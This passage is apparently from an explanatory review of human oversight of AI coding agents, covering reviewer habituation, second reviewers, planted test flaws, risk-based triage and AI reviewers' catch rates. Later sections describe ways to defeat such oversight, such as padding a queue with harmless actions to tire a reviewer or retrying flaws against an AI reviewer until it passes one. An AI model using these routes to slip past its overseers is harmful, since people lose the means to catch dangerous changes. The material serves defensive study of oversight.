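The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a steady approval rate commented about as much as before.

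Yu and colleagues ruled out smaller pull requests as the reason approval rose, since agents' pull requests did not shrink over the period. Approval also rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which is hard to explain if the only cause was that agents improved.

Reviewers became less likely to approve code written by people, with the approval rate falling from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. In the same projects, the rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% to about ten points above the rate for people's code. These figures cover all the reviewers together and don't follow individuals, so a change in who was reviewing could account for some of the difference.

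Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the code, which is a large gap in the study. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, or if reviewers learned which changes were safe, it was reasonable to approve more changes. Yu and colleagues see the fall in comments as a sign of habituation, but reviewers would also have had less to comment on if the code was better.

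The share of approvals could also rise without reviewers becoming less strict, because the study counts reviews rather than pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one of her three reviews is an approval. If the next request needs only one round of comments, the share is one in two, although she approved both requests and may have been just as strict.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the requests were waiting in a longer queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. But the records include only the time each review was submitted, so the delay could include more careful reading.

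### What changed in the comments

In a follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) examined what reviewers wrote in the same 11,429 reviews, so their finding that approvals rose is not independent confirmation. They expected the 10,104 comments on specific lines to become vaguer or more repetitive as reviewers lost interest.

Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the comments seemed just as substantial. The variety of the vocabulary, how predictable the words were, how often comments mentioned specific code and how often they asked for something to be done did not change reliably with experience. The average comment was also about as long at the end (17.5 words) as at the start (17.6).

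A more sensitive method did find a change. The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared each reviewer's early and late comments. These differed more than when the researchers shuffled that reviewer's comments at random. But reviewers changed in different directions, and some may have moved to different kinds of work, which would change what they wrote about without making them less careful.

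The method would not detect fading attention very well either. A program that used these numbers to guess whether five comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history scored 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later".

Changes in approval rates also tended to come before changes in how often comments mentioned specific code, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. A team that watched for careless comments as an early warning would therefore probably notice too late, if at all.

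Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found what seems to be the opposite trend. In their sample of public projects, more than half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human work, which suggests that people had become less willing to merge agents' code unchecked.

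Both trends could be real, because one concerns whether anybody reviews a change and the other how they review it. A project might require a review of every pull request while its reviewers spend less time on each. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such trends can depend on how researchers count reviews. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

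To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many flaws of similar difficulty the same reviewers caught early and late, but neither set of records includes this. There is fairly good evidence that people grow more willing to approve agents' code, but only indirect evidence that they catch a smaller share of its flaws.

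## Whether second reviewers, planted tests and AI reviewers raise the catch rate

If one reviewer misses most planted flaws, a team can add a second reviewer, plant its own flaws to test reviewers, send them fewer review requests, or have an AI agent also review the work. How much a second check adds depends mainly on whether it misses the same flaws as the first.

### What a second reviewer should add

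A flaw gets past *k* independent reviewers only if they all miss it. If each catches a share *h* of flaws, together they catch a share of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*, as in the "many eyes" argument.

In the code review experiment with the unchecked negative number, 21% of reviewers found the flaw. If that were every reviewer's catch rate, two would catch 38% of such flaws and three would catch 51%, but it would take ten to pass 90%. False alarms add up too. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, and one objection stops a change, three reviewers would stop 14% of them.

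The formula fails when some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching three planted flaws in ten and no chance of catching the other seven. Each reviewer still catches 21% overall, but extra reviewers add little:

| Reviewers | Caught if all flaws are equally hard | Caught if 7 in 10 are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 27% |
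| 3 | 51% | 29% |
| 10 | 91% | 30% |

For two reviewers, the shortfall equals the variance of *h* from flaw to flaw, which is 0.10 in this example. An attacker who picks flaws that nobody recognises moves the result towards the values in the right-hand column, or lower. The groups who checked spreadsheets probably also fell short of the formula because *h* varied between flaws.

### Relying on the other reviewer

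A second reviewer may also look less carefully because someone else has already checked. Cymek (2024) tested this in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, using 320 images made to resemble mammograms. Participants had to find the letter E, which appeared in about one image in ten.

People who worked alone found 40% of the targets, so the formula for independent misses predicts that two of them would find about 64%. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%. The members of these pairs each did slightly better than people working alone, perhaps by chance. At their own rates the formula predicts 73%, so their misses were close to independent. The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, though both numbers were tiny.

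In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and missing for the last 80. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and the first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last 80 images, the second inspectors found 34% of the targets, the first inspectors found 44% and people working alone found 36%. Those differences could be due to chance. The pairs still found 67% between them.

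Relying on the first reviewer seems to do more harm in other settings. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another experiment, where people had other tasks to do at the same time, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's results checked much less. Second code reviewers usually can also see the first reviewer's approval and have other work to do.

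Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk medicines. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one check and 2.12 with two, or 29% fewer. However, *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking lowers error rates. Most studies in that review had not established whether the two checks were independent.

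Many double-checks by nurses are not independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a signed record doesn't prove that the second nurse checked independently. She may only have confirmed what her colleague told her, which is called a primed check. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study on children's wards, describes such checks as "performative at best". One nurse said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted medication hazards, participants noticed or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out only one of the seven double-check steps.

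A software team could ask two reviewers to record their verdicts before either sees the other's. This takes almost no extra effort, but Cymek's pairs found about the same share of targets whether or not the second person saw the first person's marks. Separate verdicts would also not help with flaws that neither reviewer can recognise.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

Airport screeners, like people at approval gates, rarely see a real attack. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that many countries require it and use it to identify weak screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain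 that a screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard have to retrain.

The system measures each screener's catch rate and may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports using the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it works.

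In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in a tenth of the ordinary displays. The students found 68.7% of the targets when there were no test displays. When the researchers mixed 50 test displays with 150 ordinary ones, the students found 74.4% of the targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

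Most of that gain came from the target that appeared in 80% of the tests, whose catch rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other target's catch rate rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the catch rate did not rise for a target that never appeared in the tests. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the frequently tested target but did not examine more of the display, which may explain why the tests did little for other targets.

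If code reviewers respond in the same way, tests full of database injections will mostly teach them to look for database injections. Attackers could then use a different kind of flaw. A team would need to keep changing the tests, and could include only the kinds of flaw its staff had thought of.

### Proposals to test people who approve agents' work

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding artificial failures and known bad outputs to the requests that people are asked to approve, then measuring how many the reviewers catch. The organisation would also track the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each. If the workload exceeded a set limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which a reviewer who misses a test could be given a break, a different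 task or retraining.

Planted tests also make flaws seem more common. Suppose a developer answers 200 permission requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. Adding 22 tests a day would make about one request in ten look malicious. If the developer wants only to be right as often as possible, as in the earlier calculation, the tests raise the catch rate from 0.7% to 46%. The developer would also wrongly refuse about four sound requests a day. At 16 seconds each, the tests would take only about six minutes a day. The benefit depends on real attacks resembling the tests.

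Planted tests take far more work in code review, because someone has to write a convincing flaw and a colleague may spend an hour reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that the results are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance. Reviewers who are judged on their catch rate may object to more things to raise it, so the employer has to count false alarms too.

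A planted flaw could also take effect outside the test. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text of its permission prompts. A flaw in a pull request is harder to contain, because approving the request may merge it, and another developer may copy the code before anyone explains the test. The Minnesota researchers planned to email a correction after approval, which would have failed if a maintainer had merged the patch first. A safer system would keep a hidden list of test items and automatically refuse to merge them, even if a reviewer approved them.

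### Sending people fewer requests

A team could instead try to save the reviewer's attention for the requests that need it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions by a coding agent, weighted towards difficult cases. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, sends those above a chosen level to a person, and allows the rest.

The model assumes that the person catches every dangerous action until she has answered *C* requests. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, her chance is 90% at the 30th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

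Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard sent to her:

| Requests before she tires (*C*) | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends the reviewer too few requests lets dangerous actions through itself, while one that sends too many tires her until she approves them. In the same model, an attacker could exploit her fatigue by submitting harmless actions before a malicious one. When *C* is 25 and the guard sends her 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sends her 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

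Turan's result comes from a simulation and, as Turan says, follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. It also rests on the optimistic assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If real developers resemble Anthropic's testers, sending them fewer requests might stop their catch rate from falling from about 17% to 5%, but raising their initial rate would take something else, such as a clearer prompt. In Yan's experiment, people who received only the more doubtful requests did no better than those who decided every request.

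*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes. It recommends basing approval requirements on an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing them once an agent has proved reliable. Basing them on risk and reversibility is sensible, but relaxing them needs care where deceit is possible, since the person behind the xz-utils backdoor also did reliable work until the project stopped checking it.

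### What AI reviewers catch

AI agents can read every change in full, and the best of them now find many flaws that human reviewers let through. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 265 real changes that had introduced or failed to remove a vulnerability in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent received the diff, the author's description and the rest of the program, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only for explaining the flaw's cause, so a vague warning about the right line did not count.

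The agents also reviewed a version of each change with the flaw repaired.

| Agent | Flaws found, of 265 | Catch rate | Repaired versions on which it reported a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 59.6% |
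| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 75.8% |
| All eight together | 242 | 91.3% | Not reported |

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the explanations as right or wrong, although it was also one of the agents being tested. Yang and colleagues checked 50 of its grades by hand, including 25 that differed from a second model's, and agreed with 46.

These rates can't be compared directly with those of human reviewers. Every flaw had already entered a real project, so any human review at the time had failed to stop it. The study shows that agents can catch many of the flaws people let through, but it doesn't measure how often agents miss flaws that people would stop. The flaws were also accidental. For planted flaws, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports catch rates of 85% to 91% for three AI reviewers.

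The last column of the table is not a false-alarm rate, because a repaired version may contain other real bugs. But somebody has to read the reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported a problem on 98% of the flawed versions and 85% of the repaired ones, so a report is only weak evidence that a change contains a serious flaw. A developer who read only the first item in each of the four best agents' reports would have learned of the flaw in roughly half the changes.

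Agents miss many of the same flaws, as people do. If the three best agents had missed flaws independently, together they would have caught almost 99%. They caught 89.8%, and the other five agents caught only four more. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, compared with fewer than one expected if their misses were independent. Yang and colleagues couldn't tell whether those flaws were unusually hard to catch, whether the agents had been trained on similar data, or whether the grading was too strict.

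In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw, but not the flaw itself. A human reviewer who read such a report might then find the missed flaw, or might assume that someone had already dealt with that part of the code.

### Combining people with AI

A person and an AI agent might catch fewer of the same problems than two AI agents would. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares human reviewers' comments on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same requests. ChatGPT also suggested only 10% of the improvements that people had suggested. About 40% of the many other points it raised were meaningful. These were mostly matters of general quality, though, and people and an AI may overlap more in the dangerous actions they catch. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' decisions to the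 classifier's raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

In 2024, OpenAI tested human reviewers working with a model trained to criticise code, using both planted and naturally occurring bugs. They caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and their main contribution was to reduce false alarms. Today's agents are much stronger, so the result is more useful for judging what people might add than for predicting current catch rates.

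### Whether an AI's verdict makes people read less

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. The radiologists who trusted wrong suggestions about mammograms are a strong example. A code reviewer could be swayed in the same way if an AI reports "no problems found", and she would have no particular line to check.

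She would also have a fairly good reason to read less, because better AI review makes the flaws that reach her rarer. If one change in 1,000 contains a planted flaw and an AI agent stops 90% of those, only about one in 10,000 of the changes it passes is flawed. The reviewer in the earlier calculation would then catch about 0.02% of the remaining flaws instead of 0.7%.

Records from real projects give only indirect evidence, and it points partly the other way. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an agent started ended after its first comment. Developers therefore don't accept whatever an agent proposes, but they may ignore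 its warnings and still assume that code it doesn't flag is sound. The study did not measure how long people spent reading or how many flaws they missed. If developers skip most of an agent's comments, some of the flaws it catches will remain in the code.

When a person and an AI reviewer check the same work, the effect of the person no longer reading it depends on the attacker. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 90% of planted flaws and the person catches 21%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 92%, so the team loses two percentage points when the person stops reading. But an attacker with access to the same AI reviewer can try one flaw after another until it reports no problem. The AI reviewer may catch almost none of the flaws chosen this way, and the person's 21% would then make up most of the team's catch rate.

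Mitchell and colleagues suggest having the reviewer record her decision before she sees the AI's. This would keep the AI's decision from influencing her first reading, but she would have to read every change without help, which is the work many teams hoped the AI would save.
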